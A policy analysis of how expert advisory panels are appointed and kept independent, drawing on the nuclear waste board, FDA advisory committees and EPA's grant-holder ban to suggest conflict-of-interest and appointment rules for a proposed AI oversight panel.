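Under *42 U.S.C. § 10262*, the Board is an independent body within the executive branch, with 11 members who serve four-year terms. The President appoints them only from candidates nominated by the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of leading scientists that advises the government. The Academy had to nominate at least 22 people for the original 11 seats and must nominate at least two for each vacancy. The Senate does not vote on the appointments.

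Each nominee must be "eminent in a field of science or engineering", and the Academy must choose nominees "solely on the basis of established records of distinguished service". The word "solely" rules out party loyalty and interest-group membership as reasons for choosing a nominee. The Board as a whole must cover the disciplines relevant to nuclear waste, but no industry or profession has a reserved seat. MedPAC, by contrast, includes people from the businesses its advice affects, but caps their number.

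A standard based on distinguished service favours people near the end of their careers. Nuclear Newswire's *Independent nuclear waste board members asked to resign* (2025) lists the Board's ten members as of January 2025. Six were emeritus professors or consultants who had left senior technical posts, and four were professors still in regular university jobs. Retired experts have no employer to please and less reason to seek a job with a contractor. In AI, however, the same standard could produce a panel of eminent computer scientists who have never tested a recent model. A drafter could instead ask for work published in the past few years on evaluating or securing large models.

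The Board must close within a year after the department starts putting waste into a permanent underground repository. The country still has no such repository for this waste, so the Board has lasted almost four decades.

### Who counts as an employee or contractor

The Academy may not nominate employees of the Department of Energy, of national laboratories under contract with it, or of organisations it contracts for high-level waste or spent fuel work. The U.S. Code sets a broader restriction for a sister body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members may not be employees of the department or its contractors, or have "any significant financial relationship" with them.

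| Tie | Waste board | Defense facilities board |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at the department | Barred | Barred |
| Job at a waste subcontractor | Probably allowed | Unclear |
| Consultancy for a waste contractor | Probably allowed | Barred if significant |
| Shares in a waste contractor | Allowed | Barred if significant |
| Research grant from the department | Usually allowed | Probably barred if significant |
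| Past job at the department or a contractor | Allowed | Allowed if no significant financial tie remains |

The waste board's rule has no look-back period, so former department employees and contractors can serve. Peter Swift, the current chair, was a senior scientist at Sandia National Laboratories. From 2011 to 2020 he was also national technical director of the department's research campaign on spent fuel and waste, according to his official biography, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Peter Swift, Ph.D*. President Biden appointed him at the same time as Lake Barrett, who once ran the department's waste office. Both men have first-hand knowledge of the programme, and neither worked for the department when he joined the Board. But Swift may have to judge research he directed, and the Board's founding statute would not require him to step aside.

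If a university has a waste contract with the department, a literal reading of the rule bars everyone the university employs, including people whose work has nothing to do with waste. A professor whose laboratory depends on a grant from the department may still be eligible, because federal law generally distinguishes grants from contracts. The rule probably doesn't bar subcontractors, since their contracts are with another company. A self-employed consultant who earns most of her income from a waste contractor could probably join too, because she is not its employee.

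The rule also applies only at nomination, so it does not stop a member from taking a job with a contractor in her second year. Section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law, partly fills this gap because the Board belongs to the executive branch. Section 208 probably would not cover a panel for the Comptroller General, so that panel's own statute would need to bar such ties throughout a member's term.

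Applying the waste board's rule to frontier developers instead of the department would exclude the developers' employees and those of firms they hire for safety work. But it would admit a researcher who resigned from a developer last week and kept all her shares. The defense board's rule against significant financial relationships would probably exclude her, though someone would have to decide what "significant" means.

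### Disagreeing with the department

The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board spent much of its early years on Yucca Mountain, the Nevada site where the department planned to bury the waste. In the 1990s, employees of the U.S. Geological Survey gathered data there on how much water would seep into the ground, because water can carry radioactive material out of a repository. After allegations that some of them had violated quality-assurance procedures, the department revised its estimates. The Board published an evaluation of the revised estimates in December 2007. If the department's employees or contractors had sat on the Board, they would have been reviewing corrections made by the department they worked for.

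More recently, the Board and the department have disagreed about how much waste will still need deep burial. In January 2026 the department asked states whether they would host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would store spent fuel and house related facilities. More than half responded. On 24 July the Board warned the department that it would still need one or two deep repositories even with the campuses, and that it should expect less from recycling spent fuel, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still needs ‘one to two’ repositories for spent nuclear fuel* (2026).

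The Board based this warning on its evaluation of the country's existing fuel. It had found that almost all of this fuel has "no plausible pathway for reuse", and that the department could not put it into deep boreholes (narrow shafts drilled far underground) without expensive treatment or repackaging that would expose people to radiation. The Board also drew lessons from a June meeting with countries that are building or choosing their own repositories, including Finland and Switzerland. It added that the department had paid more attention to finding sites than to building the organisation and procedures needed to run them.

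The department's best evidence for its plan was the states' interest, which helps show where the facilities could go but not whether decades-old fuel can be recycled. The department may have had better arguments, but Exchange Monitor reported no technical reply from it. Four days after the Board's letter, the administration named five candidate states for waste storage, according to *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026). The administration had probably chosen them before the letter arrived.

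The Board had already urged Congress and the department in March 2025 to create a workable path to a repository, according to Nuclear Newswire's *NWTRB asks DOE, Congress to take action on geologic repository* (2025). It could repeat this advice without risking a contract, but it could not make anyone follow it.

The 2026 letter also shows how empty seats can weaken a board's advice. By then Swift was apparently the Board's only member. He had led the work that estimated Yucca Mountain's long-term safety, and was later chief scientist of the project's lead laboratory when the department applied for a licence. A critic could argue that someone with this career was bound to recommend deep burial. That criticism would be less persuasive against the advice of March 2025, when the Board had at least eight members from several disciplines.

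### Empty seats and expired terms

Congress gave the President 90 days to appoint the first members and gave the Academy the same 90 days to nominate them, so the President would have had no time left if the Academy had used all of its own. The deadline passed in March 1988, and President Reagan appointed the first chairman, Don Deere, on 18 January 1989, according to biographies published by the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board. The statute started every original term in April 1988, so Deere's four-year term ended in April 1992 and the delay shortened it by about nine months. The Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *First Report to the U.S. Congress and the U.S. Secretary of Energy* (1990) lists only eight members, two years after all 11 should have been in place.

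Later presidents also let seats stay empty. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board Still Waiting for New Members*, an undated article apparently from President Trump's first term, describes a year with no visible effort to fill vacant seats or replace members whose terms had expired. In September 2024 three seats were vacant, according to Exchange Monitor's *Biden appoints slate of new members to Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board* (2024). Four of the eight sitting members were appointees of President Obama, and their four-year terms had probably expired by early 2021.

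Members whose terms had expired could stay because a 1995 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board*, lets members serve until a successor takes office. The law keeps experienced people on the Board when appointments are delayed, but it also makes the delays easier to tolerate. Members on expired terms lose some independence, since the President can replace them at any time by appointing someone else.

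President Biden appointed six members in September 2024, bringing the Board to ten. Four months later, the White House told every member except Swift to resign within two days or lose their positions. At least one refused and heard nothing further. In July 2025 the White House dismissed seven members, leaving only Swift, according to *Trump axes nuclear waste oversight panel* (Camacho, 2025).

There is no sign that the Board's advice prompted the dismissals. *Trump dismantled the nuclear waste oversight panel* (Camacho and Doyle, 2025) reports that Swift attributed the January demand to a wider effort to shrink the government. But the episode exposed a large gap in the Board's protection. The Academy's list restricts whom the President can appoint, but the section that creates the Board does not limit whom he can dismiss or how long he can leave a seat empty.

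The Board kept its staff and funding, and it was still holding public meetings in June 2026, according to Exchange Monitor's *NWTRB hears international waste repository plans* (2026). The President does not appear to have appointed any replacements. The Board's founding section sets no quorum, so a single member can apparently keep it working. Nuclear Newswire's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that the defense board also had only one member left in October 2025 and had lost its quorum. An AI panel's statute should probably set a quorum for formal recommendations but let the remaining members publish individual opinions, so that readers can tell the panel's agreed view from one person's.

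### Panels chosen by the body they advise

The Department of Energy itself announces the members of another board, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board. In July 2026 it named 20 people, including executives from Chevron, Marathon and the reactor company X-energy, according to Rigzone's *Chevron, Cheniere Reps Join DOE SEAB Board*. More than half hold senior positions at energy companies. Business experience is useful on a board that advises on energy policy, but if the department could fill its scientific review board in the same way, it could choose people who profit from its programmes.

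The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, also appoints its own outside reviewers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. A commission that wants to catch its staff's mistakes has good reason to choose demanding experts, and it knows which skills it lacks. It is more likely to choose weak reviewers when it is under pressure to approve reactors quickly. Camacho reported in July 2025 that administration officials had directed the commission to apply minimal scrutiny to reactors backed by the departments of Energy or Defense. If the commission complied, it could find demanding reviewers inconvenient and choose more lenient ones when seats came open. Having to choose from a shortlist drawn up by outsiders would make that harder.

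The Comptroller General's position differs from either agency's because GAO does not build the AI models its panel would help examine. Letting the Comptroller General choose the panel is therefore less risky than letting a developer or an AI regulator choose its own reviewers. Outside nomination would mainly guard against favouritism in the Comptroller General's choices. Rules on ties to developers would still be the main protection against industry influence.

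### The price of a shortlist

An academy's shortlist makes it hard to appoint someone unqualified, and it gives rejected candidates and the public some assurance that scientists assessed the candidates. But the appointing authority still chooses between the names and can pick the more agreeable one. The waste board's statute does not require the Academy to publish its list, so outsiders cannot easily see whom a president passed over. It also sets no conflict-of-interest rules for the people who draw up the list. In AI, those people might well have research funding from developers, and they could favour colleagues with similar ties without breaking the rule for nominees. They should therefore also have to file public declarations of interests.

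The defense board uses a weaker form of the same idea. The Academy keeps a list of qualified people to help the President choose members, but the President does not have to choose from it. A standing list saves time because the Academy can do much of the search before a seat opens.

It is hard to tell from the waste board's record how much time outside nomination adds, because the record combines the Academy's work with presidents' delays. The White House may be more responsible than the Academy for the long vacancies. In 2026, GAO took about 19 weeks to advertise MedPAC's vacancies and announce its choices, without waiting for an academy. A separate nomination stage could add months to that. If a panel has only one biosecurity expert, even a six-month gap could leave GAO reviewing several new models without advice on biological weapons.

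A statute could reduce the delay by requiring the Academy to keep at least two vetted candidates ready for each field and giving the Comptroller General 60 days to choose among them. If the Comptroller General missed the deadline, the Academy's first choice could take the seat automatically. Members could stay for up to six months after their terms ended, which would cover an ordinary delay without letting the Comptroller General avoid an appointment for years.

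## Drug advisory committees and the measured effect of financial ties

Keeping employees and contractors off a panel is worthwhile only if financial ties change experts' advice. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Its outside advisers vote in public and declare at least some of their ties to drug companies, so researchers can compare how members with and without ties voted on the same drug.

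### How the committees work

FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, each covering a field such as cancer drugs or medical devices. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), most members serve for up to four years as special government employees, and FDA adds temporary members when a meeting needs particular expertise. Members hear presentations and public comments, then often vote on whether FDA should approve a drug. Some committees have a non-voting member who represents industry and is exempt from the conflict rules.

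FDA makes the final decision, but it usually agrees with its advisory committee's vote. Its action matched the committee's recommendation in 262 of 298 cases from 2010 to 2021, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). This agreement does not prove that the advice was decisive, since FDA's staff and the committee study the same trials and may reach the same view. Daval and colleagues found in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023) that when FDA and a committee disagreed, FDA was more likely to favour approval.

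Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form about interests linked to the topic. It covers current investments, jobs, consultancies and grants, including those of a spouse or dependent child, as well as speaking and expert witness work from the past 12 months. FDA staff look for financial interests covered by section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest law. They also look for "appearance issues", such as a close relationship with someone at the company, that could make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality.

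If FDA finds a problem, it can recuse the member or let her take part. It does the latter by granting a waiver for a financial interest, or an "appearance authorization" for other ties that could make her seem partial. FDA must publish a waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, with the size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver. In January 2025, it let a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of shares in two competing firms advise on an injection for leg pain. Its reasons were that the committee needed the member's expertise and that the shares made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. FDA does not publish appearance authorizations because, it says, federal ethics rules generally require it to keep them confidential.

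Conflicts are much more common in some fields than in others. Between June 2018 and September 2024, the 17 drug committees in one GAO table sent 2,566 invitations, which led to 123 recusals and 51 waivers. The cancer committee accounted for about a quarter of the invitations but nearly half of the recusals and waivers, probably because many cancer specialists work on company trials. A panel on frontier AI would draw on a profession with similarly close ties to industry, so FDA's averages may understate how hard it would be to fill.

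### Two studies of members' votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., *JAMA*, 2006) was the first large study of these votes. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue FDA for more disclosure. The study used transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie, and at 22% of them, more than half of the committee's members did. FDA recused members only 1% of the time.

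The study found 76 meetings with a yes-or-no vote on a specific drug. It excluded unanimous votes and meetings where no member had a financial tie, because these cannot show whether members with ties voted differently from their colleagues. In the remaining 23 meetings, members with a tie to any affected company were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one. For example, if 60 out of 100 members without ties supported a drug, about 66 out of 100 members with ties would.

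The association came from members with ties to competitors of the drug's maker, even though those members' financial interests might have been expected to turn them against the drug. Ties to the maker itself had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings could be used to test this. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry.

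Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. She separated members whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, from members who also had ties to its competitors.

| Member's tie | Study | Association with a vote for the drug | Statistically significant? |
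|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Lurie and colleagues | Relative risk 0.74 | No |
| Competitor | Lurie and colleagues | Relative risk 1.20 | Yes |
| Either | Lurie and colleagues | Relative risk 1.10 | Yes |
| Sponsor only | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 1.49 | Yes |
| Sponsor and competitors | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 1.16 | No |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 4.97 | Yes |

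The figures from the two studies are on different scales because a relative risk compares probabilities and an odds ratio compares odds. If an unconflicted member had a 60% chance of supporting a drug, an odds ratio of 1.49 would mean a conflicted member had about a 69% chance. For a member who served only on the sponsor's advisory board, the chance would be about 88%.

The studies disagree about which financial ties matter. Pham-Kanter's result deserves more weight because her sample is much larger. Her result also makes more financial sense, since a member paid by several rival companies has no obvious financial reason to favour one of them. But her study period includes all the years that Lurie and colleagues studied, so the two studies are not independent tests.

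An AI expert who consults for five developers is not necessarily a safer panelist than one who consults for a single developer. Her ties may balance out when the panel is judging one company's model, but when it considers tests for the whole industry, all five clients may want the same answer.

Later research has not settled whether financial ties affect members' votes. Cooper and Golec (2019) found a consistent but weak association between ties and votes for approval in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. They found stronger evidence that members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, influenced their votes. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and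 Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and also judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed.

The evidence on people who address the committees is more consistent. In the same review, public speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. This is unsurprising because companies can pay for supportive patients to travel to the meeting. A panel whose own members have no ties can therefore still hear slanted evidence, so its witnesses should have to declare who funds them.

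### Would the results have changed?

Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts, and the majority stayed on the same side at every meeting. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Much of this difference may be due to arithmetic rather than bias. If a committee votes 10 to 2 for a drug and three of the ten supporters have ties, excluding them cuts the margin from eight votes to five, even if their ties had no effect on how they voted. The researchers also found no relationship between the share of members with conflicts and the committee's overall vote, which is some evidence against the idea that a few conflicted members persuade the rest.

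The result was different at a February 2005 meeting on the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Committee members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside the study's period and is remembered because it was so unusual, so it is weak evidence of how often ties decide a vote. It does show that ties can matter when unconflicted experts are almost evenly divided.

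A few members with financial ties can more easily change the outcome of a vote on a small panel. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that the FDA's cancer committee voted 6 to 3 against an AstraZeneca breast cancer drug in April 2026. Two members changing sides would have reversed that result, as they would on a nine-member AI panel that split the same way.

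### Payments after the vote

These studies cover ties that existed before or during a meeting, but a member can also hope for money later. In *Science* (2018), the journalist Charles Piller examined payments to 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs between 2008 and 2014, using a federal database of companies' payments to doctors from 2013 to 2016. Forty of the physicians received more than $10,000 in personal payments or research support from the maker of a drug their committee had voted to approve, or from a competitor. Of those 40, 26 received more than $100,000, including seven who received more than $1 million.

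The larger sums include research money that went to universities and payments from rival companies, which might have preferred a vote against the drug. Jonathan Halperin, a cardiologist who had voted for AstraZeneca's blood-clot drug Brilinta, objected that more than $1.9 million listed under his name had gone to Duke University for a large trial. He chaired the trial's data monitoring committee. Leading specialists also attract industry money whether or not they have sat on a government panel, so the payments do not show that anyone was rewarded for a vote.

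Even without a secret deal, an adviser can see that a good relationship with the industry will help her career. FDA requires members to declare a prospective employer but not payments they merely expect. David Kessler, a former head of FDA, thought a ban on later payments was worth discussing, though he expected it to be difficult and to deprive the government of some experts. Halperin shared the concern about future rewards, and pointed out that some medical organisations already ask people who write treatment guidelines to avoid financial relationships with affected companies for a period afterwards. An AI panel could adopt a similar rule, which would need to cover consultancies and research funding as well as jobs.

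### Why it is hard to show cause

No study has randomly assigned consulting contracts to FDA advisers and compared their votes. Companies choose their consultants, and they are likely to choose people who already think well of their products. Pham-Kanter's most striking result, on members of a sponsor's advisory board, is also the one that this selection could most easily explain. A doctor who admired a drug before joining the sponsor's board might have voted for it without being paid.

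Other problems could hide a real effect. FDA screens members before they vote, so the people with the most worrying ties may never appear in the data. Members can also leave ties off their forms, or FDA can decide not to announce them. Piller found that 11 of the 17 physicians who later received the most money had acknowledged support from competing companies in journal articles published near the time of their service. FDA had publicly noted none of these ties. A study that relies on FDA's announcements would count such people as unconflicted, which would make members with and without conflicts look more alike than they are.

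Drafters can justify excluding someone with financial ties without knowing whether those ties caused the person's bias. A panel full of a company's chosen consultants will lean towards that company, whether its money changed their minds or it hired them because they already agreed. But the cause affects which rule will work. If payment creates the bias, selling the shares or ending the contract should remove much of it. If companies select sympathetic experts, their sympathy will outlast the contract, so a two-year look-back period will do little and a panel with varied views is a better remedy.

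### The argument for exclusion and the cap on waivers

Supporters of exclusion can accept that the average effect is small. Lurie and colleagues argued that courts would never tolerate a comparable bias in a jury, although committee decisions affect far more people. They also noted that seven of the 16 committees they studied had declared conflict rates of 20% or less, so FDA could evidently find experts without ties in many fields. Piller's figures are also encouraging, since 34 of the 118 panel members he counted (107 physicians and 11 federal scientists) took no industry money after serving.

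Congress moved towards exclusion in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, which limited how often FDA could grant waivers. GAO gives the limit as 95% in the 2008 fiscal year, falling by five points a year to 75% in 2012. These percentages make more sense as shares of the 2007 waiver rate, which would mean a cut of a quarter over five years. GAO describes them as the maximum ratio of waivers to places at meetings, but allowing waivers for three-quarters of all places would have restricted almost nothing. Two studies that GAO reviewed found fewer waivers after late 2008 and linked the fall to the Act.

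Congress removed the cap in 2012. Medical Xpress (2013) reported on an analysis, led by former FDA official Wood, that called the removal a top priority for the pharmaceutical industry. Wood feared that panels dominated by experts with industry ties would be more likely to dismiss evidence of a drug's risks.

The strongest evidence against the cap comes from Cooper and Golec, who found that members' average expertise fell sharply after the 2007 Act. Votes for approval rose, although a reformer worried about industry influence would have expected them to fall. Perhaps less expert members find it harder to challenge a company's presentation. But Cooper and Golec compared one period with another, and other things may have changed, including which drugs FDA sent to its committees. The fall in expertise is easier to attribute to the Act than the rise in approval votes, since the Act directly affected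 who could take part.

Excluding people with conflicts can also deprive a panel of the person it most needs. In 2005, before the cap existed, one committee reviewed the heart risks of the diabetes drug muraglitazar without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. A 2008 GAO review found that FDA sometimes could not find suitable experts without financial interests in the product or issue, according to The Gray Sheet's *Advisory panel conflicts*.

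In a survey reported by HBW Insight's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea* in 2024, current and former members asked FDA to make more use of experts with conflicts of interest. The consulting firm that ran the survey prepares drug companies for committee meetings, so its clients have a stake in the result.

There is less evidence that strict rules leave seats empty. Recusals for financial conflicts removed about one in 20 people invited to the drug committees between 2018 and 2024. That figure excludes experts who never applied because they expected to fail the conflict check, but it does not suggest that committees were unable to meet. FDA also did not greatly increase its use of waivers after the cap ended. In every fiscal year from 2015 to 2024, fewer than 4% of meeting participants received waivers. If the cap had been keeping out many essential experts, the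 use of waivers would probably have risen more.

FDA has vacancies now. On 30 September 2026, FDA (2026) announced a national drive to recruit voting members and consumer representatives for its committees. Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) describes some of the consumer vacancies as immediate. But Congress had lifted the cap 14 years earlier, so the cap is unlikely to be the cause. Slow appointments, low pay or doubts about whether FDA will call a meeting could discourage candidates just as easily.

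### What disclosure can and cannot do

Disclosure seems to let committees keep experts who have financial ties while warning everyone about those ties. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers looked briefly at a jar of coins from a distance and guessed its value, with help from advisers who had examined it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. In one version, the volunteers learned that their adviser would earn more from a high guess.

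Disclosure made the guesses less accurate. Advisers suggested higher values when they knew that the guessers had been told about the advisers' incentive, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration. The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, or may feel that disclosure frees them to push their own interests.

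Guessing coins differs greatly from reviewing a drug or an AI model. The advisers in the experiment had no professional reputation at stake, and the guessers had no second expert to consult. On a real panel, a member who exaggerates does so in front of colleagues who know the subject. But the experiment does capture the harder problem of working out how much to discount biased advice. An auditor who learns that a member owns $40,000 of a developer's shares cannot tell from that declaration whether her view of a safety test is wrong, or by how much.

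In January 2002, FDA began asking committee members at product-specific meetings to disclose the type and value of each conflict, and whether it involved the sponsor or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that members did this in almost every case, but that the change had little effect on how many conflicts they had or how often FDA recused them. The policy did not require the competitor's name, and the share of disclosures that named the competitor fell from 54% to 1%.

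Disclosure forms also depend on members' honesty. FDA officials told GAO that they rely on what members report and do not check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant. An AI panel's secretariat could at least compare declarations with published papers, as the European Union's AI Office said it would do for its own panel.

The patient and consumer representatives who sit alongside scientists on FDA committees can also have industry ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied these representatives in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*. According to HealthDay's *FDA Patient, Consumer Reps Often Tied To Pharma-Funded Groups* (2026), they reviewed nearly 240 meetings from 2013 to 2022 and found that at almost 40% of them, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group partly funded by drug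 companies, often without disclosing it. A form that asks only about personal income would miss such a tie if the representative received none of the money.

### FDA's policy in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit the appointment of employees of drug companies and other companies it regulates as official committee members. It allowed exceptions where the law requires an industry representative, and in rare cases where only an industry employee has the necessary expertise. Company employees may still attend meetings and present their views.

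The policy will probably have little effect on drug approval votes. Federal law requires an industry representative on committees that review new drugs, but these representatives do not vote, and everyone in the room knows whom they work for. The studies of voting cover doctors and scientists who vote while holding shares, grants or consultancies, and the new policy does not bar them.

FDA has been less open about how it judges those members' ties. In 2019 it withdrew its public guidance, including a ten-step method for deciding whether a member had a conflict and could still take part. It planned to publish a new version, which a 2012 law required, but had not done so by March 2026. GAO recommended that FDA set a date for the new guidance and publish its current method in the meantime, and the health department agreed. If the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, had an AI panel, it would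 be awkward for GAO not to publish its own method.

FDA also consults its committees much less than it used to. About half of new drugs went to a committee in 2010 but only 6% in 2021, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. The meeting in April 2026 was the first on a drug in nine months. According to a STAT News report from that March, summarised by the research group NCHR, FDA said it was holding few meetings to avoid undue industry influence. Cancelling a meeting prevents conflicted members from voting, but it also deprives FDA of advice from the members without conflicts. An AI panel's statute could prevent this by requiring a minimum number of meetings a year and letting the members call one themselves.

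## When independence rules are used to remove experts

Officials can use conflict-of-interest rules to replace experts whose advice they dislike. In October 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed every member of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. Officials said both actions were meant to make the advice independent, but critics saw them as purges. An AI panel could face the same dispute, because almost anyone qualified to serve will have some tie an official could object to.

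### EPA's ban on its own grant holders

The EPA has 22 advisory committees, which review the science behind its decisions on subjects such as air quality and pesticides. For years, a scientist with an EPA grant could serve on one as long as she stayed out of matters that affected her grant. Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, ended this practice with a one-page directive. It excluded anyone who currently held an EPA grant as a lead or joint investigator, or who would otherwise benefit substantially and directly from one. Staff of state, tribal and local government agencies could keep their seats even if their agencies received grants.

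Pruitt reasoned that scientists who depend on an agency for money may hesitate to criticise it. According to EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), members of three committees had received over $77 million in EPA grants in three years while serving. His concern had a precedent, since Congress had barred employees of the Energy Department and its waste contractors from the nuclear waste board. Pruitt also wanted more members from state governments and neglected regions, and faster turnover. *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a further aim of removing what Pruitt and others perceived as a bias towards regulation.

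The $77 million in grants is weaker evidence than it looks. Research grants mostly pay for staff, students and equipment. EPA awarded them through a competition with outside reviewers, so an official could not easily punish a critic by cutting off her funding. Under EPA's own handbook, there "generally should be no question" that a scientist who had won such a grant could give independent advice on other projects.

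EPA made sitting members choose between their grants and their seats. Peter Adams, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was on a panel about airborne particles when EPA contacted him in March 2018. He kept his grant, and EPA ended his service. Another scientist, Johnston, lost his place on the Science Advisory Board in the same way, according to Courthouse News. Elizabeth Sheppard instead gave up her role on a $3 million grant to stay on the clean air committee, according to a case summary by Midpage (2019). These choices show that the grants mattered to the scientists, as Pruitt assumed, but not that the money had affected their advice.

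Courthouse News quoted a complaint that the replacements often had weaker scientific credentials or came from "the regulatory community". Nine states and the District of Columbia told a New York court that the directive tilted the committees towards the industries EPA regulates. The directive removed academics who would otherwise have held seats, though it did not require EPA to fill those seats from industry.

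### Why the courts struck down the ban

EPA initially won in court. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2019), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed a challenge by three scientists and several health groups, holding that the law left such choices to the agency and that the directive was lawful anyway. A Massachusetts judge dismissed a similar case, but an appeals court revived it in March 2020, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020).

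By then EPA had lost a suit in New York brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), Judge Cote considered whether EPA had given adequate reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts overturn an agency decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and an agency that reverses a settled policy has to explain why.

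Cote found that EPA had given almost no explanation. It had not shown why its existing system of financial disclosure, continuing ethics checks and publicly recorded recusals was inadequate, and it could not cite any grant holder who had given biased advice. It had apparently not counted how many members held grants, or considered whether losing them would leave the committees unbalanced. It had also ignored that people like Adams had planned their research around the terms EPA had given them. The letters EPA offered as evidence were mostly complaints about geography and a lack of new members.

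Congress had suggested a more careful approach. In a statement accompanying a 2016 spending law, it told EPA to write a scientific integrity policy for its Science Advisory Board. The policy could treat grants as one possible sign of bias, alongside others such as a member's public statements, and GAO had to review and approve it. EPA produced no evidence that it had sent the directive to GAO.

A federal appeals court in Washington reversed the 2019 ruling in April 2020. Its three judges were unanimous and included appointees of both parties, according to E&E News' *D.C. Circuit hands down ‘resounding win for science’*. Judge Tatel (2020), in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*, faulted EPA for neither mentioning nor explaining its break with past policy. He also held that EPA should have got the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics, which writes the conduct rules for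 the executive branch. But he rejected the scientists' argument that an agency may never be stricter than those rules, and wrote that EPA could still exclude people it had once allowed to serve if it explained why. The courts left open whether a well-reasoned bar on grant holders would be lawful.

Less than a week before Tatel's ruling, Cote had cancelled the grant ban. In June, EPA (2020) announced that it would not appeal and would return to its earlier policy. It accepted that any future blanket ban should be an ethics regulation approved by the Office of Government Ethics. But winning in court did not give the scientists their seats back. The directive had been in force for almost two and a half years, and Cote's order did not require EPA to reopen any committee's membership.

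A panel advising the Comptroller General might have even less protection. The Administrative Procedure Act does not cover Congress, and a court could well decide that it does not cover GAO either. No one could use the Act to challenge a careless funding bar that Congress wrote into the panel's own statute.

### A funding bar aimed at the wrong money

Pruitt's directive applied to public grants but not to private salaries. Federal ethics rules already allowed many company employees to advise on general policy. In an official example that Tatel quotes, a chemist whose employer is developing an AIDS vaccine may help recommend standards for AIDS vaccine trials, because the standards would affect all such companies alike. After October 2017, a chemical company's toxicologist could advise EPA on general testing standards, but a professor with an EPA grant to study the same chemicals could not.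 The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that sued over the directive, complained in *Scott Pruitt Deals Yet Another Blow to Independent Science Advice* that Pruitt's friends in industry were turning conflict of interest "on its head".

The exemption for state agencies made the rule harder to defend. If an EPA grant compromises a university chemist, an identical grant would presumably also compromise a chemist at a state agency. The exemption did serve Pruitt's other goal of bringing in more state officials, but that goal has little to do with financial independence.

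The ban also removed people whom EPA had already judged to be good scientists. *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020), by the Emmett Clinic, a Harvard law clinic that filed briefs in three of the cases, argues that scientists who win highly competitive grants are likely to be leaders in their fields. Grant holders could have served once their grants ended, but active researchers tend to apply for the next grant before the current one runs out.

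A funding bar should depend on whose work the panel examines. EPA's committees assessed the agency's science, so it was reasonable to ask about its grants, but the committees also advised on rules that could cost companies a great deal. Excluding people with agency grants but not people with company ties was bound to shift the membership. An AI panel for an auditor would mainly examine frontier developers, so the bar should cover salaries, fees, shares, grants and computing credits from developers. Some evidence from drug committees links company ties to favourable votes, whereas EPA offered no such evidence about its grants.

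Public research money should not exclude anyone from such a panel. A grant from the National Science Foundation gives a computer scientist no stake in whether a developer's safety test was adequate. If GAO were auditing a federal institute that tests AI models, a member with a grant from that institute would have a conflict, but she could step aside from that audit and stay for the rest. A loosely worded bar on money from "any body with an interest in AI policy" would exclude her and most university researchers. Before adopting any funding bar, drafters should list the kinds of people who would remain eligible and who employs them, which EPA apparently never did.

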